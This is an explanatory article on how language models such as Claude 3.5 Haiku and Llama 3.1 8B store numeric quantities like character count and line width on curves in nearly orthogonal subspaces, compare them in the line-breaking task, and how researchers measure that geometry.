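# How language models keep different numeric quantities in near-orthogonal subspaces, and how they compare them

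## Background: how a language model holds a number, and the line-breaking task

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Good predictions often depend on numbers that the text doesn't state, such as how many characters are in the current line or how long the lines usually are. Models compute these numbers as they process the text and store each one as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, studies how models keep several numbers apart in this shared space and how they compare them. Much of what we know so far comes from studies of how models start a new line when the current one is full.

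### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of integers, not letters. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, mostly common words and fragments of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) puts the vocabularies of BERT, an older family of small models, at roughly 30,000 to 50,000 tokens. A token's number doesn't encode its spelling or length, so a model can learn that "aluminum" has eight letters only indirectly, from the text it trains on.

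The model then swaps each integer for a vector, an ordered list of numbers that training has fixed for that token. The list has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3, by Luisto's count. From there the vectors, one per token, pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other part, a small feed-forward network known as the MLP, works on each token by itself. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so for a vector x one layer amounts to:

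x → x + attention(x), then x → x + MLP(x)

After the last layer, a final map turns the vector into the model's prediction of the next token, which is a probability for every entry in the vocabulary.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own but lets layers pass information to one another by writing into it and reading from it. The list of numbers at one token and one layer is called an activation, and researchers look for a stored count or length in these activations.

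According to Elhage and colleagues, whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured what each layer adds in seven families of open models and found that in five of them, a layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. A number that is easy to find after layer 2 may therefore be gone or have a different form by layer 20, so claims about where a model holds a quantity have to name the layer.

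### Directions, angles and subspaces

The vectors a = (3, 4), b = (4, −3) and c = (4, 3), each of length 5, show the geometry in two dimensions. The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so a·c = 12 + 12 = 24 and a·b = 12 − 12 = 0. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 24/25 = 0.96 for a and c, an angle of about 16°, and 0 for a and b, so they are perpendicular, or orthogonal.

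If a network stores two numbers along orthogonal directions, it can change one without changing the reading of the other. Suppose it stores the first number as the distance along a and the second as the distance along b. It can read the first number by taking the dot product of the activation with (0.6, 0.8), the vector of length 1 that points along a. At the point (3, 4), the reading is 5. If the second number grows and moves the point by b to (7, 1), the reading is still 4.2 + 0.8 = 5. If the second number were stored along c instead, the same increase would move the point by c to (7, 7), and the reading would rise to 9.8 even though the first number had not changed.

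A subspace is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat region that passes through the origin. Two subspaces are orthogonal when every direction in one is perpendicular to every direction in the other. A floor and a wall are not orthogonal in this sense, even though they meet at a right angle, because they share the line where they meet. Two orthogonal planes need at least four dimensions, for instance one plane for the first two coordinates and one for the last two. For the approximate case, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls two subspaces δ-orthogonal, for a tolerance δ, if the dot product of any unit vector in one with any unit vector in the other is at most δ in absolute value.

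A space of n dimensions holds at most n directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but it holds many more if the angles between them can be anywhere from 84° to 96° (cosines between −0.1 and 0.1). Luisto surveys how many more, because language models seem to store different concepts along almost perpendicular directions.

Near-orthogonality is weak evidence that a model has learned to separate two quantities, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal too. Take two random unit vectors in d dimensions and rotate the space until the first vector lies along the first axis. Their cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of the second vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d and a typical coordinate is about 1/√d in size. In two dimensions that is 0.71, an angle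 of 45°. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of the open model Llama 3.1 8B, it is 0.016, or 89.1°. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, write that two random vectors in high dimensions are "almost always almost orthogonal". Random subspaces are also nearly orthogonal. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports an average angle of about 88.7° between random subspaces of a few dimensions each, in a residual stream of roughly 4,000 dimensions.

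So a small cosine is expected even if the model has arranged nothing, and it must be compared with a baseline before it counts as a finding. Random vectors are the obvious baseline but not always the right one, since real activations do not spread evenly over all directions. In Luisto's measurements, the token vectors at the input of GPT-2 have an average cosine of 0.27 with one another, while random vectors of that width would average zero and rarely exceed 0.1 in magnitude. The choice of baseline can change how surprising a result looks. In Llama 3.1 8B, Patrawala and colleagues calculate that a cosine of −0.1 between the outputs of neighbouring layers lies six standard deviations from what random vectors would give. When they instead drew the two vectors independently from the real outputs of those layers, a typical case of cancellation was about three standard deviations from the baseline.

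### Attention heads

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one token to another. Each attention layer contains many heads that run side by side, and each head adds its own output to the residual stream. A head works in four steps:

1. It multiplies the vector x at the current token by a learned matrix Q to get a query, and the vector y at each token it can read from, the current one and those before it, by a matrix K to get a key.
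2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key. This is the score of that token.
3. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. If there were only two tokens to choose from, scores of 2 and 0 would become weights of 0.88 and 0.12.
4. It multiplies the vector at each of those tokens by a matrix V, averages the results using the weights, multiplies the average by a matrix O and adds the product to the residual stream at the current token.

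Q and K act only through their product, because the score equals xᵀ(QᵀK)y, and the same is true of O and V. Elhage and colleagues therefore split a head into two maps. The query-key map determines which positions the head attends to, and the output-value map determines what it copies from them.

Each head also works in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. Q and K map the activations into this space, and can stretch, drop or rotate directions as they do. Two vectors that are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream may therefore be well aligned inside a particular head and get a high score, so the angle between two quantities in the residual stream does not determine whether the model can compare them.

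### Why one number may take several dimensions

The simplest way to store a number is along a single direction, with larger values further out. This is one half of the linear representation hypothesis. As Engels and colleagues state it, the hypothesis holds that models represent each concept along a line, and that an activation is a sum of a few such pieces from a very large set. Earlier studies supported the hypothesis by recovering latitudes, longitudes and birth years from single directions.

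A single straight line is an awkward way to represent numbers when the model must tell many neighbouring values apart. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online in October 2025), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, illustrates this with character counts up to 150. The vectors for 41 and 42 must be far enough apart to distinguish despite noise, and 150 such gaps in a row make the vector for 150 enormously longer than the vector for 1. Stretching the line further does not help much, because layers rescale their input to a standard size before using it. The rescaling preserves mostly direction, and a straight line seen from the origin covers less than 180° however long it is, which leaves an average of little more than 1° per count.

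At the other extreme, the model could give each count its own perpendicular direction. That would use 150 dimensions for one quantity. It would also make a slightly wrong estimate as bad as a very wrong one, because 41 would be no closer to 42 than to 120. A curve that winds through a few dimensions avoids both problems. It keeps the vectors at similar lengths and neighbouring counts close but distinct. Gurnee and colleagues found such curves in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

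Extra dimensions also help the model compare numbers. An attention head computes scores with dot products, and if both numbers lie on lines, the dot product only multiplies them. For a width of 50, a count of 60 would then score higher than a count of 50, so the score would not peak where the two match. If the numbers lie on curves instead, the head can rotate one curve so that matching values line up.

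Researchers had found curved representations before the work on counting. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. By intervening on the circles, they showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used them for calendar arithmetic. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) have since found, in *Spokes, not a Ring*, that the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B behaves like seven separate states with nothing meaningful between them, so a smooth curve through a set of averages does not show that the model uses every point on it.

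Gupta and colleagues also report that the main direction for clock time lies at 88° to the plane of the weekdays. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically makes an angle of about 88.7° with any given plane, so the 88° alone is unremarkable. Their steering experiment is better evidence that the two quantities are separate. Pushing the activation around the weekday circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted, while a push of the same size off the circle, in the direction that distinguishes late from early, shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

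### The line-breaking task

Source code, email archives, chat logs and court rulings often come as fixed-width text, in which every line ends at the last word boundary before some limit. The line break is a token like any other, so a model trained on such text lowers its training loss by predicting it correctly. Even small models can learn to do this. Gurnee and colleagues cite an earlier study that found predicting line breaks in fixed-width text among the top 400 clusters of skills in a model with 70 million parameters.

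The running example is a three-line prompt with a limit of 50 characters per line. The first two lines have 49 and 47 characters. The third stops after 42, at "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight remain, so the correct next token is a line break. A second version of the prompt changes the atomic number from 13 to 50, which makes the element tin. That word fits, so the correct next token is "tin".

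| Quantity | Meaning | Aluminum prompt | Tin prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character count | characters since the last line break, including the current token | 42 | 42 |
| Line width | maximum line length, inferred from earlier lines | 50 | 50 |
| Characters remaining | line width minus character count | 8 | 8 |
| Next-word length | characters the next word would add, with its space and full stop | 10 | 5 |

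None of the four quantities is given in the input. The only numbers in the prompts are atomic numbers, and tin's equals the line width by coincidence. To get the character count, the model has to add up the lengths of tokens, which it receives only as integer IDs. The next-word length is the length of a word that has not been written yet, so the model must predict "aluminum" before it can determine that the word will not fit.

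The line width is even less certain than the table suggests. Each earlier line break only gives bounds, because the last word on the line fit and the first word of the next line did not. The first line has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the limit is from 49 to 52. The second line does not narrow this range. At a limit of 52, "aluminum" and its full stop would just have fit. Gurnee and colleagues study how the model makes approximate use of the lengths of the preceding lines, but leave open how well it reasons from such bounds.

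To test how well Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks, researchers stripped the line breaks from a collection of prose and put new ones in at limits of 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

The task requires two comparisons, which the model handles differently. First, it compares the character count with the line width by rotation inside attention heads to find out how much room is left. Then it compares the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. It holds these two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that do not.

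## The geometry of storing a number on a curve and comparing two numbers

Both comparisons in the line-breaking task reduce to basic trigonometry and vector algebra. Researchers developed much of this mathematics to explain curves they had already seen, so its agreement with the measurements is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

### Three ways to store the counts from 1 to 150

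Layers rescale their input, so the angles between the vectors matter most. If the counts lie on a straight line through the origin, there are no angles between them, and every count ends up at the same point. A line that misses the origin separates the counts by angle, but unevenly. Suppose neighbouring counts are one step apart and the line is closest to the origin at its middle, 20 steps away. The 150 counts then span about 150°, but 75 and 76 are 2.9° apart while 149 and 150 are only 0.2° apart. Moving the line out to 75 steps makes the gaps more even (0.8° and 0.4°), but the whole range covers only 90°.

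With 150 perpendicular axes, every pair of counts is 90° apart, but noise greatly weakens the signal. Suppose noise leaves the model unable to distinguish counts from 40 to 44, so it writes the average of their five vectors. That average has a length of only 0.45, and the reading along the axis for 42 falls from 1 to 0.2. This much uncertainty is realistic, since the probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the count from an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku had a typical error of about five characters.

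On a curve, blurring does little harm. Put count i on a circle at the angle θ = 2πi/200, which is 1.8° per count. (A period of 150 would make 150 and 1 neighbours, so the circle needs some slack.) The average of the vectors for 40 to 44 still points at 42 and keeps 99.9% of its length. The gaps are small, though, and a single circle has only 360° to share out. The way to get more is to add a second circle in two further dimensions that turns five times as fast:

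x(i) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ) / √2

All vectors still have length 1, and neighbouring counts are now 6.5° apart.

| Storage | Dimensions | Angle between 41 and 42 | Angle between 41 and 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line passing 20 steps from the origin | 2 | 0.7° | 126° |
| Perpendicular axes | 150 | 90° | 90° |
| Circle of period 200 | 2 | 1.8° | 142° |
| The same circle plus one five times as fast | 4 | 6.5° | 84° |

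Gurnee and colleagues argue that winding curves make the best trade-off between dimensions and resolution. A toy experiment suggests that a shortage of dimensions pushes networks towards such curves. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on twelve features whose correlations ran in a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposed pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own perpendicular axis.

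### Comparison by rotation

Now put the line width k on the same slow circle as the character count i. The plain dot product of the two vectors is cos(2π(i − k)/200), which is highest when the line is already full. That is too late to be useful. The fix is for the query-key map of an attention head to turn the query by eight steps, or 14.4°, before taking the dot product:

score(i, k) = cos(2π(i + 8 − k)/200)

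This score peaks at k = i + 8, whatever the width. The same rotation therefore detects "eight characters left" on both 50-character and 120-character lines.

In the aluminum prompt, i = 42 and k = 50 give a score of exactly 1, but the peak is very broad. At i = 30, with 20 characters still to go, the score is cos 21.6°, or about 0.93. Adding the fast circle narrows the peak. Eight steps on that circle are a turn of 72°. Its contribution is 1 at i = 42 and cos(5 × 21.6°) = cos 108°, or about −0.31, at i = 30. Averaging the two circles gives 1 at i = 42 and 0.31 at i = 30.

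The difference matters once the head turns scores into attention weights. Suppose the head multiplies the score by 10 and can otherwise attend to only one token, whose score is always 5. With the slow circle alone, the line break that carries the width gets a weight of 0.99 whether 8 or 20 characters remain, so the weight doesn't distinguish the two counts. With both circles, the weight is 0.99 at 8 characters remaining and 0.13 at 20.

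The fast circle repeats every 40 counts, so at i = 2 it contributes 1 again, the average score is 0.65, and the line break gets a weight of 0.82 when the line has hardly begun. Adding circles that turn two, three and four times as fast as the slow one fixes this, because the five cosines add up to exactly zero at a mismatch of 40 counts, but it increases the number of dimensions to ten.

So far we have assumed that count and width share the same planes. Suppose instead that the count's circle occupies the first two coordinates and the width's circle the next two. The vectors are then (cos α, sin α, 0, 0) and (0, 0, cos β, sin β), and their dot product is 0 for every count and width. Rotating the count within its own plane leaves the dot product at 0, so the map must also carry one plane onto the other. A head can do this if Q selects the first two coordinates and rotates them by 14.4°, while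 K selects the last two without rotating them. Both vectors then land in the same two coordinates of the head's small internal space, and the score is the same cosine as before. Claude 3.5 Haiku is an intermediate case, since its count and width curves are weakly aligned before the boundary heads act on them.

With each number on a single line, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, the score can only multiply the two. This is true of every query-key map M: if the count is i times a vector u and the width is k times a vector w, then

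score = i · k · (uᵀMw)

and this has no peak at any width.

The argument is correct, but it doesn't rule out a threshold. A line that misses the origin has a constant coordinate, so the count is (1, i), the width is (1, k), and the most general score is a + b·i + c·k + d·i·k. For a fixed k this is still a straight line in i, so it has no peak, but it can cross zero. With a = 8, b = 1, c = −1 and d = 0, the score is i + 8 − k, which is positive when fewer than eight characters remain. A head could use this to detect that the end of the line of text is near, but it could not respond to one particular distance from the end and drop off on both sides of it.

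One more coordinate is enough to bring the peak back, and it need not make a circle. Store the count as (1, i, i²) and the width as (1, k, k²), so that each traces a parabola. The score

−(i + 8 − k)² = −(i + 8)² + 2(i + 8)k − k²

contains only products of an entry from the first vector with an entry from the second, so a query-key map can compute it. It is 0 at i = 42 and k = 50, and −144 at i = 30. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, make the general point behind this. A linear map can read off only those functions of a number that the vector already contains as coordinates or as sums of coordinates. To make every polynomial up to order p readable, a curve of unit vectors needs p + 2 dimensions, one of which only keeps the length at 1. The extra dimensions give later layers more functions to choose from.

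The parabola's last coordinate runs from 1 to 22,500, so vector lengths vary widely, and rescaling squeezes the large counts together. Centring and shrinking the numbers first would help. Circles avoid the problem altogether, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length.

### Comparison by a flat boundary

An attention head compares the character count at the current token with the line width at an earlier line break. The second comparison, between characters remaining and next-word length, does not need an attention head because both numbers are already at the current token. The model can add their vectors and get the result from the sum.

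Write r for the characters remaining and ℓ for the length of the next word. Store r along a unit direction u and ℓ along a unit direction v, and let c be the cosine between them. The relevant part of the activation is r·u + ℓ·v. Reading it along v − u gives

(r·u + ℓ·v)·(v − u) = r(c − 1) + ℓ(1 − c) = (1 − c)(ℓ − r)

This is positive exactly when the word is too long. A word with ℓ = r still fits, so the boundary between "fits" and "does not fit" should be half a character above zero. The boundary is flat and perpendicular to v − u. With c = 0, the reading is 10 − 8 = 2 for "aluminum" and 5 − 8 = −3 for "tin".

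The distance between the two cases depends on the angle between u and v. Dividing the reading by the length of v − u, which is √(2 − 2c), gives a distance in activation space of √((1 − c)/2) for each character of difference between ℓ and r. For perpendicular directions, this is 0.71. It shrinks as the directions come closer together and reaches zero only when they coincide, at c = 1.

So a flat boundary requires only two distinct directions. Gurnee and colleagues say that the near-orthogonal arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku makes the decision to break the line easy. It does, but directions at 60° would also allow a perfect flat boundary, with less room for noise. If breaking lines were the only goal, opposite directions for u and v would be better than perpendicular ones, because the distance is greatest at c = −1, where the activation contains only the difference ℓ − r.

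Perpendicular directions let a later layer read each number by itself along that number's direction. Reading the activation along u gives r + c·ℓ, which equals r only when c = 0. At other angles, a later layer can still recover r by reading along (u − c·v)/(1 − c²), but that vector has length 1/√(1 − c²), which is greater than 1, so it amplifies noise by that factor.

| Cosine c | Distance per character of difference | Reading along u when r = 8 and ℓ = 10 | Noise factor of the corrected reading |
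|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.00 | −2 | no correction possible |
| 0 | 0.71 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 13 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 17 | 2.29 |

Orthogonality therefore suits a model that uses the two numbers in several ways. The subspaces may also be perpendicular because the numbers vary independently, regardless of how the model uses them. This follows from a theorem about independently varying factors, discussed with the controlled-training experiments.

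In real models, quantities lie on curves, whereas this derivation put them on lines, but it still works if the curves bend only slightly. A flat boundary needs a direction along which the projection keeps rising as the number grows, and on a circle the projection can rise for at most half a turn. On the slow circle above, the numbers from 1 to 15 cover about 25° and lie almost on a straight line. The numbers from 1 to 150 cover 268°, so no direction in the circle's plane works for all of them. A flat boundary therefore suits short ranges, such as word lengths and the last few characters of a line.

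### Why the curves ripple

The cosine similarity between the vectors for two counts drops below zero as the gap between the counts grows, then rises above zero again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, after the ripples next to a sharp peak in signal processing, and attribute it to fitting many values into few dimensions.

The construction starts from an arrangement that might be ideal for a model: 150 unit vectors in a ring, each similar to its close neighbours and perpendicular to all the rest. Their pairwise similarities form a 150 × 150 matrix with a narrow band of high values along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Vectors with exactly these similarities take up about 150 dimensions. Keeping only the matrix's five eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues gives the best five-dimensional approximation in the least-squares sense.

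The result can be worked out by hand. Every row of the matrix is the row above it, shifted by one place. Matrices of this kind are called circulant, and their eigenvectors are always sines and cosines. Keeping five means keeping a constant, one slow sine-cosine pair, and one pair that turns twice as fast. If the original band is very narrow, all five have nearly equal weight, and the similarity between two counts that are d apart becomes

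s(d) = (1 + 2 cos φ + 2 cos 2φ) / 5, where φ = 2πd/150

This is 1 at d = 0. It falls to 0 at a gap of 30 and to −0.25 at 45, then rises to 0 at 60 and to 0.2 at 75, on the far side of the ring. The narrow peak needed many fast waves to cancel everything away from the diagonal. Without them, the slow waves remain there as ripples. The false alarm at i = 2 in the example with two circles has the same cause.

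Gurnee and colleagues also produced ripples without sines or cosines, by simulating 100 points on the surface of a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbours on either side in the sequence and repels all others, and the sequence closes into a ring. The points settle into a winding curve whose similarity matrix shows two rings beside the diagonal. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding a dimension increases both the winding and the ringing. In three dimensions, the simulation produces a shape like the seam of a baseball, which resembles the curves that Modell and colleagues found for colours, dates and years.

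From one early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku to the next, the similarity peak around each count narrows and the ripples beside it get higher, as expected if the model packs a sharper peak into about the same space.

Ringing appears whenever many values share few dimensions, with near values attracting and far values repelling, so ringing alone is weak evidence about how a model computes. Comparison by rotation requires something more specific. A single linear map must slide the curve along itself, sending the vector for 42 to the vector for 50, 43 to 51, and so on for every count.

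Most winding curves, including those from the simulation, allow no such map. In six dimensions, a linear map is fully determined by where it sends six independent vectors, which leaves no freedom to choose where it sends the other counts. Curves built from sines and cosines do allow one. Shifting the ring of 150 vectors by one place leaves the similarity matrix unchanged, so it also leaves the space of the top five eigenvectors unchanged. Within that space, the shift is a rotation that turns the slow pair by 2.4° and the fast pair by 4.8°. Repeating it eight times gives the rotation that a boundary head would need. The parabola also allows such a map, since (i + 8)² = i² + 16i + 64 is a linear combination of its coordinates, but that map stretches vectors.

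The curve for the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is close to this ideal. Gurnee and colleagues found that Fourier components (sines and cosines of the count) explain at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible for that number of directions. They attribute the gap to dilation, meaning the model represents large counts more coarsely than small ones. A curve made of pure sines and cosines has the same resolution everywhere, and an exact slide requires this, so the slide in the model can only be approximate.

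Llama 3.1 8B shows a similar mixture of regularity and noise. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) averaged its activations for each character count and found that three principal components hold 96.8% of the variance of the averages. An ideal helix, with one circle and a third axis along which the count increases, captured 69% of the variance when they measured the fit on individual tokens. The averages look much cleaner than the activations the model works with at any one token. Sliding along a helix takes slightly more than a rotation, because each step also adds a fixed amount along the third axis. A linear map can add that amount only if the activation contains a constant.

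### Where the curves come from

These constructions assume that nearby values have similar vectors. Modell and colleagues study this assumption without choosing a particular construction. They suppose that each value has its own unit vector, that the vector changes continuously with the value, and that the cosine similarity of close values depends only on how far apart the values are. If two values a small distance d apart have a similarity of about 1 − a·d², the straight-line distance between their vectors is about √(2a)·d, because the squared distance between unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Adding up these small steps gives their theorem that the length along the curve between two vectors is proportional to the difference between their values.

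The constant √(2a) measures resolution. It is 0.031 per count for the slow circle and 0.113 for the two circles together, which are the earlier 1.8° and 6.5° converted to radians. A sharper similarity peak has a larger a and so requires a longer curve, and a long curve on a small sphere has to wind. The assumption covers only close values, so the similarity between distant values can still ripple.

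The assumption of even spacing does not always hold, though. In GPT-2 small, the years of the twentieth century lie along a curve in almost perfect chronological order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years are spaced further apart than earlier ones. After a linear scale failed, Modell and colleagues got a good fit (a correlation of 0.99) with a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. Because they chose this scale after the fact, the fit describes the curve more than it tests the theory.

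*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the similarities from text. It starts from how often two words occur near each other, compared with chance. For months, this depends mostly on the time between them, so January occurs near February about as often as June occurs near July. This translation symmetry makes the table of co-occurrences circulant, like the ideal similarity matrix. Simple word-embedding models such as word2vec are known to learn the leading eigenvectors of this table, which are sines and cosines, so they arrange the months in a circle without being explicitly trained to.

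The theory also predicts the sizes of the waves. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, with a decay length σ, a wave of frequency k has an amplitude proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²k²). Slow waves are therefore the largest and dominate the first principal components, while faster ones appear as ripples in the later components. For sequences with two ends, such as historical years, the frequencies are not whole multiples of a basic one. Projected onto any two components, the years should trace looping Lissajous curves. Karkada and colleagues confirmed this in embeddings trained on Wikipedia, except for kinks at the two world wars, where so many articles discuss those years that the symmetry breaks. The activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B also matched the predicted shapes.

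Karkada and colleagues found that the months still formed a circle after they erased all information about which months occur together, because words like "ski" and "beach" also indicate the season. They also proved that a linear readout of the underlying number becomes steadily more accurate as more waves become available, because sines of increasing frequency can add up to a closer approximation of a straight line. A linear probe can therefore read a number accurately from a strongly curved representation, so its success does not show that the model stores the number on a line.

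This explanation may not cover the character count. Karkada and colleagues mention the line-breaking curves as part of their motivation, but their proofs concern words that occur in text. No word means "42 characters into the line", so the model has to compute that number from the lengths of tokens, and it has no table of co-occurrences for it.

Prieto and colleagues reproduced the circle of months in an autoencoder that learned only from which words appear together in text. They also trained networks on tasks without such correlations. In one, a network added numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, and each pair of numbers appeared only once. The numbers still formed circles, because the network used sines and cosines to do the addition. Accuracy was 94% when the researchers kept only the directions for those sines and cosines, and it fell to 3% when they removed only those directions.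 They call features of this second type value-coding, meaning that a quantity has its shape because a computation needs the coordinates.

The character count looks like a value-coding quantity, since the model computes it and then uses it in a comparison. But the shape of the curve can't settle whether it is one. Symmetric statistics automatically produce curves that slide along themselves, and a model that compares numbers by rotation would benefit from the same kind of curve whatever the statistics were.

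## How the curves and the angles between them are measured

To find out which geometry a model uses, researchers need activations labeled with the quantity's value. Gurnee and colleagues used their rewrapped prose, where a short program can compute the character count, line width and characters remaining at every token. For next-word length they used the length of the true next token, so the label is wrong whenever the model expects a different word.

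### From labelled text to a curve

The procedure for the character count has five steps:

1. Run the model on the text and record the activation at each token after a chosen layer.
2. Average the activations of all tokens that have the same count. This gives 150 vectors, in which topic, grammar and everything else unrelated to the count should largely cancel out.
3. Run PCA on the 150 averages and keep the first few directions. They span the subspace, and the averages, joined in order, trace the curve.
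4. Train a probe for each count. Gurnee and colleagues used a logistic regression with 150 classes, which learns one weight vector per count and turns an activation into a probability for each.
5. Take a large dictionary of sparse features, average the activity of each feature at each count, and keep the features whose activity rises and falls smoothly as the count grows.

The dictionary is learned from ordinary text without labels, which are used only at the end to pick out the features that respond to the count.

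The results are four views of the same object, and Gurnee and colleagues use each for a different job.

| View | How to read the count from one activation | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse features | from which features are active, and how strongly | finding out what the model tracks |
| Subspace | from the activation's projection onto the subspace | removing or replacing the count in an experiment |
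| Curve | from the nearest point on the curve; a longer projection means more confidence | following how layers build and turn the representation |
| Probes | from the probability of each count | tracing single counts through the weights of an attention head |

Other features may use some of the same dimensions as the subspace, so an experiment that deletes the subspace could delete them too. Gurnee and colleagues think this risk is small for the character count, because the count is active at almost every token, which leaves little room for other features to share its dimensions.

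### Comparing two quantities

Suppose a model has only four dimensions and tracks two quantities, A and B, with four values each. The average activations are:

| Value | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0, 10) | (0, 1, 3, 10) |
| 2 | (−1, 1, 0, 10) | (0, −1, 3, 10) |
| 3 | (−1, −1, 0, 10) | (0, −1, −3, 10) |
| 4 | (1, −1, 0, 10) | (0, 1, −3, 10) |

A moves around a square in the first two coordinates, and B moves around a rectangle in the second and third, so they share the second axis. The fourth coordinate is constant, so subtracting each column's mean removes it.

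The simplest comparison is a matrix of cosines between every vector for A and every vector for B, using either averages or probe vectors. For character count and line width, the matrix shows which counts align with which widths, and so whether a head has shifted one curve relative to the other. In the example, every entry is small (0.22 or −0.22) even though the two planes share an axis, so small cosines do not establish that two subspaces are orthogonal.

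Joint PCA is PCA on the pooled vectors for both quantities. Two orthogonal planes would need four components. Here three components explain all the variance (75%, 17% and 8%), so the planes share an axis. A plot of the first two components would be misleading even though it would show 92% of the variance, because the square for A would appear as only two points.

Principal angles compare two subspaces. The smallest is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives the standard method, which puts perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace into the columns of two matrices, V_A and V_B. The singular values of V_AᵀV_B, which measure how strongly that matrix stretches its main directions, are the cosines of the principal angles. In the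 example, the singular values are 1 and 0, so the angles are 0° and 90°.

Studies summarize the list of angles in different ways. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026), which examines two quantities in image-recognition networks, reports the smallest angle, which would be 0° for two planes with angles of 0° and 90°. *Arithmetic in the Wild* averages the cosines, which would give 0.5 for the same planes. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses a score that runs from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 when the larger contains the smaller. Averages are easy to misread because they can hide a shared axis. Planes with angles of 0° and 90° share an axis, but their average angle is 45°, the same as for planes with two 45° angles, which share none.

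None of these numbers depends on how far the activations move along each direction. The overlap ratio does. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, define it as

overlap(A ← B) = variance of B along A's top components / total variance of B

B has a variance of 1 along the shared axis and 9 along its own axis, so A's two components capture 10% of B's variance, while B's two components capture 50% of A's. The ratio also depends on how many components the researchers keep. If they keep only B's first component, it captures none of A's variance, and the ratio doesn't reflect the shared axis. For each network, *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* therefore keeps the same number of components at every stage of training, usually enough to capture more than 90% of the variance.

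B can interfere seriously with A even when the ratio is low. The 10% of B that falls in A's plane has a variance of 1 along the second coordinate, the same as A's. A later layer that reads A along that coordinate would pick up B just as strongly.

Two quantities with low overlap may still be related, because a linear map may carry one curve onto the other. Hu and colleagues therefore add canonical correlation, which looks for a direction in each set of activations so that the projections onto the two directions are as correlated as possible. This method needs plenty of data, because with nearly as many components as data points, the correlation reaches 1 even if the data are unrelated.

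### Errors that fake or hide orthogonality

Random subspaces are nearly orthogonal too, so each measure needs its own chance value. For two random six-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the average principal angle is about 88° and the smallest is about 86°. *Keep It CALM* (2026) gives the chance value of the average squared cosine as k/d for two k-dimensional subspaces in d dimensions, which is 0.0015 in this case. *Arithmetic in the Wild* used 1,000 pairs of random subspaces in Llama for its comparison.

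Shuffled labels are a stricter baseline. Researchers assign the counts to tokens at random and repeat the whole procedure. The resulting subspaces tend to align with the directions in which activations vary most, so they usually overlap more than random subspaces do. If the real subspaces overlap less than the shuffled ones, high dimension alone doesn't explain the separation. Hu and colleagues shuffled labels to test a related question, whether the numbers 1 to 9 keep the same arrangement across tasks. The mismatch between tasks averaged 0.010, compared with at least 0.077 after shuffling.

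If the means are not subtracted in the four-dimensional example, the constant 10 dominates and all the cosines lie between 0.93 and 0.95. For the same reason, two quantities in perpendicular planes would look almost identical. To check for this problem, one can subtract the mean and see whether the result changes. When the two quantities come from different kinds of token, each group needs its own mean. For example, line width is measured at line breaks and character count at ordinary tokens, so subtracting a single common mean would leave in the difference between the two kinds of token.

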